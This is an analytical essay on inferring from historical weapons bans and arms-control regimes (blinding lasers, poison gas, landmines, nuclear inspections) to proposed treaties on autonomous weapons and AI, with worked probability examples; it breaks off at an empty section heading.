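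The method of agreement can mislead when all the cases are successes, because failures may share the same feature. The five fast-growing economies that Geddes discussed all repressed labour, but so did many slow-growing ones. The method of difference avoids this problem by comparing a success with a failure, but the two cases must be alike in almost every other way. Mill thought that neither method could settle political questions. To learn whether tariffs make a country rich, he would have needed two countries alike in everything except their tariffs, and he saw no prospect of finding them.

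Even a perfect match would often mislead, because both methods assume that a cause always produces its effect. Suppose an office raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%, and a researcher finds two countries that are identical except that only one has an office. There is a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6) that only the country with the office succeeds, a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) that only the other country succeeds, and a 48% chance that both have the same outcome. She will miss the effect or get it backwards about two times in three.

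Mill's methods work better for ruling out explanations than for confirming them. A circumstance is not necessary for success if a measure succeeded without it, and it is not sufficient if a measure failed when it was present.

### The laser ban as a model

A dispute over autonomous weapons shows how much these comparisons can achieve with real cases. In 2015 the campaign group Human Rights Watch published *Precedent for Preemption*, a memorandum arguing that the 1995 ban on blinding lasers is a model for a ban on "fully autonomous weapons", which would select and attack targets without meaningful human control. The group addressed the memorandum to delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that countries can extend by adding protocols about particular weapons. The laser ban is Protocol IV of that treaty, and it prohibits lasers designed to blind people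 permanently.

The laser ban is an attractive precedent because states agreed to give up a weapon they could soon have had, before anyone had used it in war. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned in 1995 that factories were about to produce blinding lasers on a large scale, at no more than the price of an ordinary rifle. China and the United States were both developing lasers to injure eyesight.

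Human Rights Watch finds five parallels between the two weapons:

- Both offend against the *Martens Clause*, a provision in the laws of war that protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific treaty applies.
- Both threaten civilians.
- Both would be cheap enough to spread to repressive governments, armed groups and criminals.
- Lawyers disagreed about whether existing law already prohibited them, and a specific treaty could settle the matter.
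- Opponents feared that a ban would hold back useful technology. Since 1995, armies have continued to guide weapons with lasers, and surgeons routinely use lasers to correct eyesight.

A ban could also appeal to powerful states because cheap weapons spread to their enemies. An advanced army would have blinding lasers to itself for 20 or 30 years at most before its enemies had them too. According to Human Rights Watch, this helped convince militaries that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon than if everybody did. The same reasoning could apply to autonomous weapons, which require no rare materials.

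The outcome in the source case was certainly good. Even a critic of the memorandum accepts that no party to the protocol has violated it and that no state has used blinding lasers in armed conflict. The protocol's role in this restraint is less clear. Human Rights Watch claims only that the stigma created by the ban "may have contributed" to it. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) reports that the United States had a national policy against using such lasers before it agreed to the protocol. It had also agreed with the Soviet Union in 1989 to avoid dangerous military activities, including the use of blinding lasers. Some of the restraint therefore came before the protocol and may have made it possible.

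### Crootof's twelve conditions

In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof replied that autonomous weapons have little in common with blinding lasers or any other weapon that states have successfully banned. She combined her study of past bans with a similar one by Sean Watts and identified twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed.

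| Condition that favours a ban | Do autonomous weapons meet it, in Crootof's view? |
|---|---|
| The weapon is ineffective | No, it is uniquely effective where humans could not survive or react in time |
| Other means can achieve a similar military aim | Not in those situations |
| The weapon is familiar and its effects are well understood | No, because no other weapon acts so independently |
| States have regulated it or similar weapons before | No |
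| It is unlikely to disrupt society or the military | No |
| Armed forces have not yet adopted it | No, some already use it |
| It causes needless injury or suffering | Not necessarily |
| It is inherently indiscriminate | No, armies can use it with discrimination |
| It is notorious enough to mobilize the public and campaigners | Yes |
| States are committed to regulating it | Most states that develop or use it are uninterested or opposed |
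| The ban is clear and narrow | No agreed line separates "fully" autonomous weapons from others |
| Others can identify violations | Only with extreme difficulty |

Autonomous weapons meet only one of the conditions that favour a ban, the involvement of campaigners. Blinding lasers met many of them. States understood exactly what they were giving up, and they could still use *dazzlers*, lasers that blind people temporarily, to much the same military effect. The ban also covers only lasers designed to blind, so an army may use a laser for aiming even if it accidentally blinds someone.

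Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet. *The Killer Robots Are Here* (Crootof, 2015) calls a weapon autonomous if it can independently select and engage targets, based on information it gathers and constraints programmed in advance. By this definition, many armed forces already had autonomous weapons, including missiles that choose their own targets after launch. If Crootof is right, it is too late for a pre-emptive ban. Landmines would then be a better precedent than blinding lasers, because armies had used landmines for decades before states banned them.

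### Too many conditions for so few bans

Twelve conditions are a lot to learn from the history of weapons bans. The appendix to Crootof's longer article covers nine historical cases. It classifies the bans on crossbows, aerial bombardment, submarines and nuclear weapons as failures, and lists cluster munitions, landmines, biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers under the heading "Un/Successful Bans". Twelve yes-or-no conditions can combine in 4,096 ways, and nine cases can illustrate at most nine of those combinations.

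With so few cases, irrelevant conditions can easily look important. Suppose a condition has nothing to do with whether a ban succeeds, and each of nine bans is equally likely to have it or lack it. The condition will still match the outcome in at least seven cases about 9% of the time. If someone tests twelve such conditions, the chance that at least one matches that well is 1 − 0.91^12, or about 68%.

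This calculation is too harsh on Crootof, because she did not pick her conditions at random. Even without looking at any history, one would expect states to resist giving up a weapon that wins battles. Watts reached several of the same conclusions in a separate study, although both had to draw on much the same limited history.

The conditions also overlap. A weapon that is effective, irreplaceable, disruptive and already in service has high military value, so those four rows are closer to one objection than to four. State commitment is hardly a separate condition, since a successful ban consists largely of states committing to it. Eleven conditions that fail to favour a ban are therefore much weaker evidence than they would be if they were independent.

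Landmines show that some of the conditions aren't necessary. According to Rosert and Sauer, armies had long used landmines and considered them lawful and indispensable. The 1997 treaty against them nevertheless almost ended their production and trade for many years. Campaigners changed the weapon's reputation by publishing photographs of victims, and studies cast doubt on its military value. How well a weapon meets these conditions can therefore change, possibly through campaigning.

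The most convincing part of Crootof's reply is the claim that states resist giving up a weapon when nothing else can do the same job. Blinding lasers had a substitute, so their ban doesn't show that states would give up a weapon that has none.

### Urgent is not the same as feasible

In its memorandum, Human Rights Watch had anticipated the objection that blinding lasers and autonomous weapons differ. It accepts that blinding lasers would not have transformed warfare and that autonomous weapons might, but argues that the differences make a ban more urgent, because autonomous weapons could start an arms race, upset the balance of power and harm far more people. Crootof answers that this argument does not address how the differences would affect states' willingness to give the weapons up.

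Human Rights Watch and Crootof can both be right, because they are discussing different quantities in the test p × B > C. Human Rights Watch argues for a higher B, the loss a ban would prevent, and Crootof argues for a lower p, the chance that the ban works. Suppose a ban on blinding lasers had a 50% chance of working and would prevent 2 units of harm, while a ban on autonomous weapons has a 10% chance and would prevent 50. On average, the laser ban would prevent 1 unit of harm and the autonomous weapons ban would prevent 5, so the autonomous weapons ban may be well worth pursuing even though it will probably fail.

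A precedent is evidence about how likely a ban is to work. If advocates answer doubts about the precedent by pointing to the size of the danger, they give a good reason to try for a ban but no reason to expect it to work.

The two quantities can also affect each other. Generals will want a weapon powerful enough to transform warfare, which lowers p. But fear of an expensive arms race can lead rivals to negotiate. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, say this fear was a primary motive for the short-lived Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of the main powers' fleets.

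### The gas ban of 1899

The closest failed case is an earlier attempt to ban a weapon before its first use. In 1899, at The Hague, European states agreed not to use projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas, but several of them used poison gas in the First World War, which began fifteen years later.

Scharre and Lamberth describe how quickly the ban collapsed. French troops threw tear gas grenades in August 1914, with no useful effect. In October, Germany fired 3,000 projectiles containing a chemical irritant at British troops, and in January 1915 it fired 18,000 tear gas shells at the Russians. Neither attack achieved anything, and the gas used against the Russians liquefied in the cold. On 22 April 1915, at Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and released 170 tons of chlorine, which killed or injured 6,000 French troops.

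When France and Britain protested, Germany replied that the declaration banned only projectiles and that its troops had used canisters. Germany had already fired gas shells twice, so better wording would probably not have saved the ban, although people often cite this loophole as the lesson of 1899. Britain used canisters of its own within months, and both sides were soon firing gas shells, 66 million of them by the end of the war.

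The failure is informative only if success was possible, and later events suggest that it was. In 1925 states agreed to a broader ban on the use of chemical weapons. All the major powers entered the Second World War with chemical weapons, and Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each stockpiled tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. Yet they hardly used gas against each other in battle. This allows a comparison of three bans:

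| | Gas, 1899 | Gas, 1925 | Blinding lasers, 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States agreed before anyone had used the weapon in war | Yes | No | Yes |
| What the ban covers | Only gas spread by projectiles | Any use of poisonous gas in war | Lasers designed to blind permanently |
| States knew how useful the weapon would be | No | Yes | Yes |
| A world war tested the ban | Yes | Yes | No |
| Result | Failed | Largely held in battle | Has held |

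By Mill's eliminations, a ban does not need to be agreed in advance to succeed, and advance agreement does not guarantee success. A world war does not always break a ban either. Whether states knew the weapon's value and whether the ban covered every way of using it could each explain all three results. Three cases are not enough to tell which explanation is right or to rule out others.

Scharre and Lamberth favour the explanation about knowledge. In 1915 the armies were desperate to end a stalemate, and gas might have ended it. Germany also feared that France would use it first. By 1939 everyone knew that gas would bring retaliation without deciding the war. They think the 1925 treaty helped by giving states a clear line to observe, but was not decisive. Japan's use of small amounts of gas against China, which had none to retaliate with, supports their view.

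If this explanation is correct, autonomous weapons look more like gas in 1899 than like lasers in 1995. Nobody yet knows how much military advantage they will bring, and a state that expects a great deal from them has a reason to avoid committing to a ban. If they are uniquely effective, as Crootof claims, a ban would face the same difficulty.

### Filling the table with past arms control

Scharre and Lamberth also provide the best available material for a four-cell table about arms control. They list 44 attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, and count each as successful if it restrained what states did. The results of three ancient laws are unknown. The table would need a middle column for the other 41 attempts, to cover partial or temporary restraint.

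| | Restraint largely held | Partial or temporary restraint | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement or law in force | 22 | 10 | 5 |
| No agreement in force | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Of the 37 cases with an agreement in force, 22 succeeded, including the laser ban, and five failed, including the 1899 gas ban. The other 10 are in the middle column. The success rate is 59% if those 10 count as failures and 86% if they count as successes.

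The row without an agreement has only four entries, and in three of them states still held back. Germany withdrew a saw-toothed bayonet in the First World War after reports that enemy troops tortured and killed soldiers found carrying one. The United States and the Soviet Union held back from neutron bombs and from anti-satellite weapons. The fourth entry is an attempted submarine ban that states never ratified. Three out of four is 75%, so restraint appears about as common without an agreement as with one.

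That comparison is nearly worthless, because the list covers attempts at arms control and leaves out most weapons that nobody tried to restrict. Scharre and Lamberth say that states usually compete in military technology without restraint. If we added fifty such weapons, the success rate without an agreement would fall from 75% to 3 out of 54, or 6%, and agreements would look extremely effective. But restraint may never have been possible for many of those weapons, in which case the possibility principle would exclude them. The estimated effect of a treaty therefore depends mostly on which unrestricted weapons we include, and the survey was not designed to settle that.

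A smaller table of pre-emptive bans is also hard to interpret. States tried to ban gas projectiles and bombs dropped from balloons before those weapons had been shown to work in war, and both bans failed in wartime. The laser ban has lasted, so one of these three bans succeeded. The table also includes four bans, set out in three treaties, that kept weapons out of places where states had not yet deployed them: Antarctica, the Moon, the seabed and, for weapons of mass destruction, outer space. All four held, which raises the total to five out of seven. But Scharre and Lamberth say that bans of this kind succeeded only where the weapons would have had little military value. Since few states wanted to arm the Moon, the success of that ban is weak evidence that bans restrain states.

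The results also depend on the date of the assessment. Treaties on missile defences and intermediate-range missiles were successes during the Cold War but collapsed later. The survey rates the 1997 landmine treaty as generally successful, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since withdrawn from it because they fear Russia.

The survey is more useful for comparing different attempts to control the same weapon. Restrictions on the use of landmines failed after 1980, while the complete ban of 1997 did much better. Attempts to control gas followed a similar course between 1899 and 1925. Scharre and Lamberth think complete bans succeed more often because everyone can see what is prohibited. Both cases fit this explanation, but in each, the second attempt also came after the world had seen more of the weapon's effects.

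### What two successes can show

Rosert and Sauer asked the narrower question of whether campaigners against autonomous weapons had chosen a good strategy. They compared the campaign with earlier ones against blinding lasers and landmines. Both earlier campaigns succeeded, so the study has no failed case for comparison.

"How (not) to stop the killer robots" compares the campaigns against blinding lasers, landmines and autonomous weapons by how each described the problem, whom it recruited and where it tried to negotiate. The three campaigns recruited support in similar ways. They differed most in how easily campaigners could explain the problem. People already understood the horror of being blinded, and landmine victims could show their injuries. Autonomous weapons cause no characteristic injury and need not look different from remote-controlled ones. Autonomy is hard to ban as a single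 type of weapon because it is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. The usual argument that such weapons cannot tell soldiers from civilians could become outdated as the technology improves.

Rosert and Sauer therefore recommend three changes:

- Campaigners should argue that letting machines decide whom to kill violates human dignity.
- They should ask for a rule requiring human control over weapons, instead of a ban on a category of weapons.
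- They should press the CCW to decide by majority vote. The convention's rules do not strictly require consensus, although its members traditionally insist on it.

Rosert and Sauer say their comparison confirms that the components of strategy they examined are necessary, but that it cannot rank them or show which combinations are sufficient. Even the claim about necessity is too strong. If 80% of campaigns recruit a well-known organization, whether or not they succeed, two successful campaigns will both have done so 64% of the time by chance alone. Comparing them with a few failed campaigns would show whether recruiting such an organization makes any difference.

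Two successes can still rule out supposed requirements. States negotiated the laser ban inside the CCW and the landmine ban outside it, so neither route is necessary. The campaign against lasers was less concerted than the other two, so success does not require a large movement. The laser ban also came before anyone had used blinding lasers in war, which shows that a campaign can succeed without photographs of the weapon's victims.

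A failed case would be most useful for testing their advice about leaving the CCW. In 2020 they thought that the thirty states then supporting a ban on autonomous weapons were too few to start separate negotiations. But they report that only 25 states supported the declaration that preceded the successful talks on cluster munitions. They think the smaller group was enough because it included influential European countries and was gaining momentum. This explanation is plausible, but to test it we would need cases in which a campaign with too little support left the CCW and failed.

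### Where the talks stand in late 2026

In 2015 Human Rights Watch hoped that states would agree to formal negotiations in December 2016 and finish a protocol within one or two years, but they did neither. A CCW meeting in December 2021 again produced no mandate for negotiations, amid opposition from Russia, the United States and others, according to Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021).

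The next major opportunity was the CCW's review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that a group of government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument but had not decided whether it should be legally binding. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued jointly with two other organizations, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations.

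Early on 21 November the conference agreed to less than that. The experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the conference used a weaker verb, as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. Most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, says Russia blocked formal negotiations.

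The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that the month before, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a call for negotiations.

The result fits Crootof's prediction that a ban would be difficult, but it barely tests her twelve conditions. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* notes that the CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can stop an agreement. Anyone who knew this rule and Russia's position could have predicted the outcome without studying earlier bans.

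Suppose an observer gave a 30% chance that states would agree on a binding treaty by 2035. If they will agree by then, this conference had perhaps a 70% chance of failing to start negotiations anyway, because one objection is enough to block negotiations, compared with perhaps 95% if they won't. The likelihood ratio is 0.70 / 0.95, or 0.74, which lowers her estimate only from 30% to 24%.

The conference also provides no evidence about whether states would obey a ban after adopting it. The 1899 gas ban is a negative case for that question because armies broke it while it was in force, but autonomous weapons are not a negative case because no ban on them exists.

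Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could still negotiate one outside the CCW, as supporters of the landmine ban did. Diplomats warned in 2021 that such a treaty would be of little use if the countries developing the weapons stayed out. China, India and Russia took no part in the landmine negotiations, yet the landmine treaty changed the behaviour of even some countries that never joined. Whether a treaty on autonomous weapons would do the same depends largely on how much the countries outside it expected to gain from using the weapons.

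## Whether the same cause would act in the new case

Comparing successes with failures can show that a treaty or a reporting office caused a good outcome. An advocate who wants to use the same measure elsewhere also needs the same cause to act there. Inferences from past cases to new ones vary in strength. In *A System of Logic*, John Stuart Mill asked why a single instance is sometimes enough for a general conclusion, while in other subjects thousands of instances without a known exception prove very little. A chemist who carefully examines a new substance once can state its properties for every sample. Europeans saw only white swans for centuries, but they were wrong to conclude that all swans are white, because Australia has black ones.

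David Hume had already doubted both inferences. Anyone who reasons from examined samples to unexamined ones must assume that nature behaves the same way in both. Experience can't prove that assumption, because any proof from experience would rely on it. Hume's doubt applies equally to the chemist and the swan-watcher, so it doesn't help us choose between precedents. Mill's puzzle is more useful. Most people agree that the chemist's inference is stronger, and if we understand why, we should also be able to tell when one treaty is enough evidence.

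### General facts and known obstacles

The philosopher of science John Norton answers that one careful measurement gives the chemist the melting point of all bismuth because all samples of a pure element melt at the same temperature. This isn't true of wax, because "wax" is a name for many different mixtures. Norton concludes that no universal rule separates good inductions from bad ones, and that facts about the particular subject justify each inference.

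Norton uses the term *fact of analogy* for the fact that covers both cases when we infer from one to the other. *Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha 2020) illustrates it with Galileo's discovery of mountains on the Moon. In 1610 Galileo saw bright points on the dark part of the Moon, just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. The points later merged with the sunlit part. On Earth, the rising sun lights mountain tops while the plains are still in shadow, and Galileo inferred that the points were mountain tops too. He needed one fact about both Earth and the Moon, that straight rays of sunlight cast the shadows, rather than a list of everything they have in common.

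In another of Bartha's examples, six things determine the price of a used car: its age, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history. A buyer who knows this can use one sale to predict the price of any car that matches on all six, even if she doesn't know how the six combine. One success of a safety measure would be just as informative if we knew which conditions determine whether the measure works, and knew that the new case matched on all of them.

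Bartha agrees with Norton that no universal rule exists, but thinks Norton excludes too many good analogies. For example, a mathematician who knows that the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter may reasonably guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. She guesses this before she knows any general theorem about both shapes, and she may find that theorem only at the end of her work. Bartha therefore requires only two looser conditions, *prior association* (a clear connection in the source case) and *potential for generalization* (no critical difference that blocks the connection in the target case).

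Judges reason in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a British case from 1932, in which a woman fell ill after finding a snail in her bottle of ginger beer. The House of Lords held the manufacturer responsible because it could have foreseen the harm and she had no chance to inspect the product. Courts later applied the ruling to an engineering firm whose careless repair made a lift fall. They refused to apply it to a defective crane, because the injured workman had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects. The reason for the ruling applied to the lift but not to the crane, even though a lift is much more like a crane than like a bottle of ginger beer.

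Norton thinks an advocate must have independent evidence for the general fact in advance, while Bartha thinks the two conditions are enough. Some arguments that pass Bartha's test turn out to be wrong. For example, nineteenth-century physicists compared glowing hydrogen to a tuning fork and searched for whole-number ratios between the frequencies of its light, which was plausible but failed. Bartha can accept such failures because his theory is about which ideas deserve testing. His standard is reasonable for an advocate who says only that an AI treaty deserves study. If she says the treaty will probably work, she should meet Norton's standard, because states can't test a treaty on a small scale first.

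### Support factors

A *support factor* is a condition that must be present for a measure to have its effect. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright uses the term to explain why policies that work in one place fail in another. One of her examples is class size. An experiment in Tennessee in the 1980s found that pupils learned more in smaller classes, and in 1996 California began cutting class sizes across the state. California suddenly needed thousands of extra teachers and classrooms, so schools hired many teachers who were not fully qualified, and most of the expected gains did not appear. Tennessee's small classes had depended on good teachers and enough space, which were easy to overlook while the experiment was going well.

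The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out how to correct for differences of this kind. In the simplest case, their formula for transfer is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

The symbols mean the following:

- x is the measure, and do(x) means that someone puts it in place, as opposed to our merely finding it in place;
- y is success;
- z is the state of the support factor, for example whether inspectors can check compliance;
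- P(y | do(x), z) is the measure's success rate in source settings where the support factor is in state z;
- P\*(z) is the share of target settings in state z, with the asterisk marking the target;
- Σ_z means that we add up the results for every state of z;
- P\*(y | do(x)) is the success rate we should expect in the target settings.

Suppose a measure succeeds 80% of the time where inspectors can check compliance and 10% of the time where they can't. If inspection is possible in 90% of source settings, the measure's success rate there is

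0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

If inspection is possible in only 20% of target settings, the success rate falls to

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24

The two calculations differ only in the mix of settings. The measure and its success rate in each kind of setting are the same in both.

A single source case can't be used to estimate the 80% success rate in settings that allow inspection, the 10% rate in those that don't, or the mix of the two. It is also likely to come from a setting unlike most of the target settings. Of every 100 source attempts, 73 succeed, and 72 of those are in settings that allow inspection. About 99% of the successes an advocate could cite therefore come from inspectable settings, although 80% of the target settings are not inspectable.

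The formula gives the success rate with the measure, so calculating the benefit requires subtracting the success rate without it. If 10% of attempts in every setting would have succeeded without the measure, the measure adds 63 percentage points in the source settings and 14 in the target.

Often there is only one target case, such as a treaty on superintelligence, and P\*(z) is then the probability that inspectors could check compliance with it. In this example, raising that probability by 10 percentage points raises the treaty's chance of success by 7 points. The minister who guessed a 0.4 chance of transfer for her reporting office could use the same method to replace her guess with a question that engineers can investigate.

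The calculation is correct only if source and target settings with the same z respond to the measure in the same way. Suppose AI companies that inspectors can't check are also racing each other, unlike chemical plants that inspectors can't check. Then the 10% from the chemical industry may be too high for AI, and the formula needs to include racing as a second support factor. The formula also needs adjusting if the measure changes z, for example, if a treaty pays for new inspection technology.

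### What one case can still prove

Single cases are easiest to defend when they are used to refute a claim of impossibility. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that, under some treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union declared the number, type and location of all the nuclear weapons the treaty limited, and let each other's inspectors check. This disproves the idea that rival powers will never show each other their most secret weapons. It proves that enemies can accept inspection of objects that inspectors can count, but not that they could verify a limit on something a spy can copy onto a disk.

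The political scientist Harry Eckstein argued in 1975 that one well-chosen case can support a theory more strongly. In a *least-likely case*, conditions are so unfavourable that we would expect the theory to fail, so success is strong evidence for it. The usual example is Robert Michels's 1911 study of European socialist parties. Michels thought that a few leaders end up controlling every large organization, and he found this even in parties committed to equality and democracy.

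A success in hard conditions can be much stronger evidence that a measure works than a success in easy ones. Suppose that in easy conditions a good outcome has a 90% chance if the measure works and a 60% chance if it does nothing. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, and a success raises a 20% prior that the measure works to 27%. If the chances in hard conditions are 30% and 2%, the ratio is 15, and a success raises the same prior to 79%.

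An advocate who uses success in a hard case to support a measure in a new one has to assume that difficulty lies on a single scale, so that whatever works in the hard case will work in all the easier ones. Inspections between the United States and the Soviet Union were hard because the two countries distrusted each other, but missiles were easy to count because they are large and owned by governments. In an AI treaty between friendly countries, trust would be easier and counting would be harder. The advocate should also explain what made the original case hard without relying on hindsight, since any success can look surprising afterwards.

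*Process tracing* means looking within one case for evidence that distinguishes between its possible causes. Alex Wellerstein did this by tracing what followed Einstein's letter to Roosevelt. For the chemical plants, a researcher could look for records showing that one plant reported a cracked valve, the office warned the others, and they replaced the same valve. If the office caused the fall in accidents, she might have a 60% chance of finding such records, compared with 5% if it did nothing. That gives a ratio of 12, three times the 4 that the minister first got from the accident figures.

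Political scientists call this kind of evidence a *smoking gun*, because we would be very unlikely to see it if the explanation were false. A *hoop test* checks something that must be true if the explanation is right. For example, if the office caused the fall in accidents, the fall must have come after the office opened. An explanation that fails a hoop test is ruled out, but passing adds little support.

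Process tracing can also uncover support factors, sometimes most clearly in a failure. Baker describes how an early system of nuclear inspections concentrated on sites that governments had declared. It repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. Policymakers then greatly strengthened the system. We learn from this history that inspectors need ways to find secret sites as well as instruments for checking known ones. Whether anyone could find a secret AI data centre is a question about the target case, which research on Iraq can't answer.

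### An atomic energy agency for AI

Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. The most popular model from nuclear governance is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments founded in 1957. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested a similar body for AI.

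Each state declares to the IAEA how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then measure the material, check the layout of each site and keep it under surveillance. To find undeclared sites, they depend heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies. This procedure requires a material that bombs can't do without and that inspectors can measure. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study, observes that when governments failed to protect nuclear secrets, they could not undo the damage. Efforts against proliferation therefore concentrated on physical things and events, namely fissionable material, weapons tests and delivery systems.

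State control made the agency's work easier, but private companies lead AI development. A 1946 American law gave a government commission ownership of all fissionable material in the country, and governments later negotiated the international rules with little involvement from private companies.

Many critics whom Hatz reviewed add that the world responded to Hiroshima with shared alarm, whereas countries disagree about the risks of AI. Vermeer wrote in 2024 that AI may never arouse the same fear, because it has no equivalent of the images of Hiroshima and later bomb tests. A serious AI accident could change that.

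The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946, had all three of these factors and failed, so we can use it to test whether they are enough. It would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international monopoly. The table compares it with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which relies on the IAEA's inspectors.

| | Baruch Plan, 1946 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | AI agency |
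|---|---|---|---|
| Trackable material | Yes, though inspection was untried | Yes | Perhaps advanced chips |
| State control of the technology | Yes | Largely | No |
| Shared alarm | Yes, a year after Hiroshima | Yes | Disputed |
| Superpowers able to destroy each other | No | Yes | No agreed equivalent |
| Demand on the leading powers | Hand the technology to an international body | Help to stop its spread, but keep their own weapons | Depends on the proposal |
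| Result | Failed | In force, with partial success | ? |

Trackable material, state control and alarm were evidently not enough. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the plan's failure to the emerging Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and political manoeuvring within countries. The treaty's success may have depended on the superpowers' ability to destroy each other, as Boudreaux and colleagues argue, or on its much smaller demands. The two cases differ in both respects, so we can't tell which mattered more. Either way, a plan for AI could have excellent inspections and wide public support and still fail because it required the leading country to give up its lead.

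The treaty's success is hard to measure. In the 1960s President Kennedy thought that 15, 20 or 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. According to Vermeer, only ten have ever acquired them, and South Africa gave its weapons up. But Kennedy's forecast may have been too pessimistic, so it is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaty. The Atoms for Peace programme, which shared civilian nuclear technology as part of the wider effort against proliferation, probably sped up the spread of weapons, although it also produced many elements of today's controls.

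### Chips in the role of fissile material

Baker makes the most careful case that AI could have the missing support factor. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialized chips, and inspectors might verify rules about training through mechanisms built into those chips. Baker considers the main difficulties one at a time and argues that preparation could make each of them manageable:

- Companies will fear that inspectors might steal secrets. Engineers would need to develop inspection methods that protect private data. Nearly all states have told inspectors where their civilian nuclear sites are, which is a comparable intrusion.
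- Inspection costs money and interrupts work. Baker's rough calculations put the direct cost of inspecting data centres at or below what states accept for nuclear inspections. The chip mechanisms would need further research to make them affordable.
- No laws or agencies for such inspections exist yet. States could begin with a limited system and expand it, because all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones.

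Baker calls a difficulty manageable if some nuclear system faced a similar or greater one and still succeeded. This shows that each difficulty can be overcome on its own, but the examples come from different systems, and an AI agreement would face all the difficulties together. It might also have less support, since Baker expects states to accept only less burdensome verification for AI as long as they treat AI security as a low priority.

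Baker found no known major failure in the strongest nuclear inspection systems, but they had faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating. If there were three attempts, a system that catches only 37% of cheats would still have a 5% chance of catching all three. Some successful cheating might also remain unknown, which would make the systems look more reliable than they are.

Sastry and colleagues, as reported by Hatz, identified two differences between chips and fissile material that matter for inspection. First, chips are not radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to detect. Second, anyone who obtains a trained model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, has the result of the training without repeating it. Nuclear weapons have no direct equivalent of this risk. Counting every chip may therefore let inspectors control who trains new models without stopping people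 from copying existing ones.

Baker's argument is about raising the transfer formula's P\*(z), the chance that inspectors could check compliance. If research raised it from 20% to 50% in the earlier example, the measure's expected success rate would rise from 24% to 45%. This is a good reason to pay for the research before anyone knows whether a treaty is possible, but it doesn't show whether states would sign one.

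### Four technologies compared

Vermeer compares four technologies. He chose them mainly because influential people already want to copy parts of how they were governed, and because they differ from one another. The first four rows below are his ratings, and the last row summarizes his account of what happened.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
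| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No (at the time of Asilomar) |
| Hard for newcomers to compete | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Controllable physical assets | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outcome of governance | Mixed, with clear successes | Mostly successful | Early success, then failure | Success at Asilomar, failure in 2018 |

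Of the four technologies, encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them, has the worst outcome and is the only one without controllable physical assets. This is not enough to conclude that AI governance will succeed if regulators can control chips, because an irrelevant yes-or-no feature has a one in eight chance of setting encryption apart from the other three. With four such features, the chance that at least one does so is about 41%.

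The history of encryption suggests another cause. In the 1970s the US National Security Agency tried to stop academics from spreading new encryption methods, which angered scientists and Congress. In 1979 it began working with them and reached an agreement on limited reviews of research. Vermeer credits this consensus for the early success. The consensus later broke down as banks and online shops came to need strong encryption and companies felt excluded from decisions. A 1996 National Academies report concluded that the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages, and within a few years the government had dropped most of its export restrictions.

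The government had no physical asset to control in either 1979 or 1996, so the lack of one can't alone explain why the policy first worked and then failed. The loss of consensus might explain it. But the growth of the internet over the same years made encryption more valuable and software easier to copy, and this may have caused both the loss of consensus and the policy's failure.

Genetic engineering shows that controllable assets are not enough. Regulators can inspect laboratories and clinical trials, yet in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies. He had broken his country's rules, and other researchers knew about the work and did not stop it.

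Vermeer's choice of precedent for AI depends on facts about future AI that nobody knows yet. He thinks an agency like the IAEA might suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor. If AI poses little risk, the loose private governance of the internet might be enough. For AI that is dangerous but cheap to build, he prefers the geneticists' approach and warns against repeating the mistakes made with encryption.

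### Matching cases by how they failed

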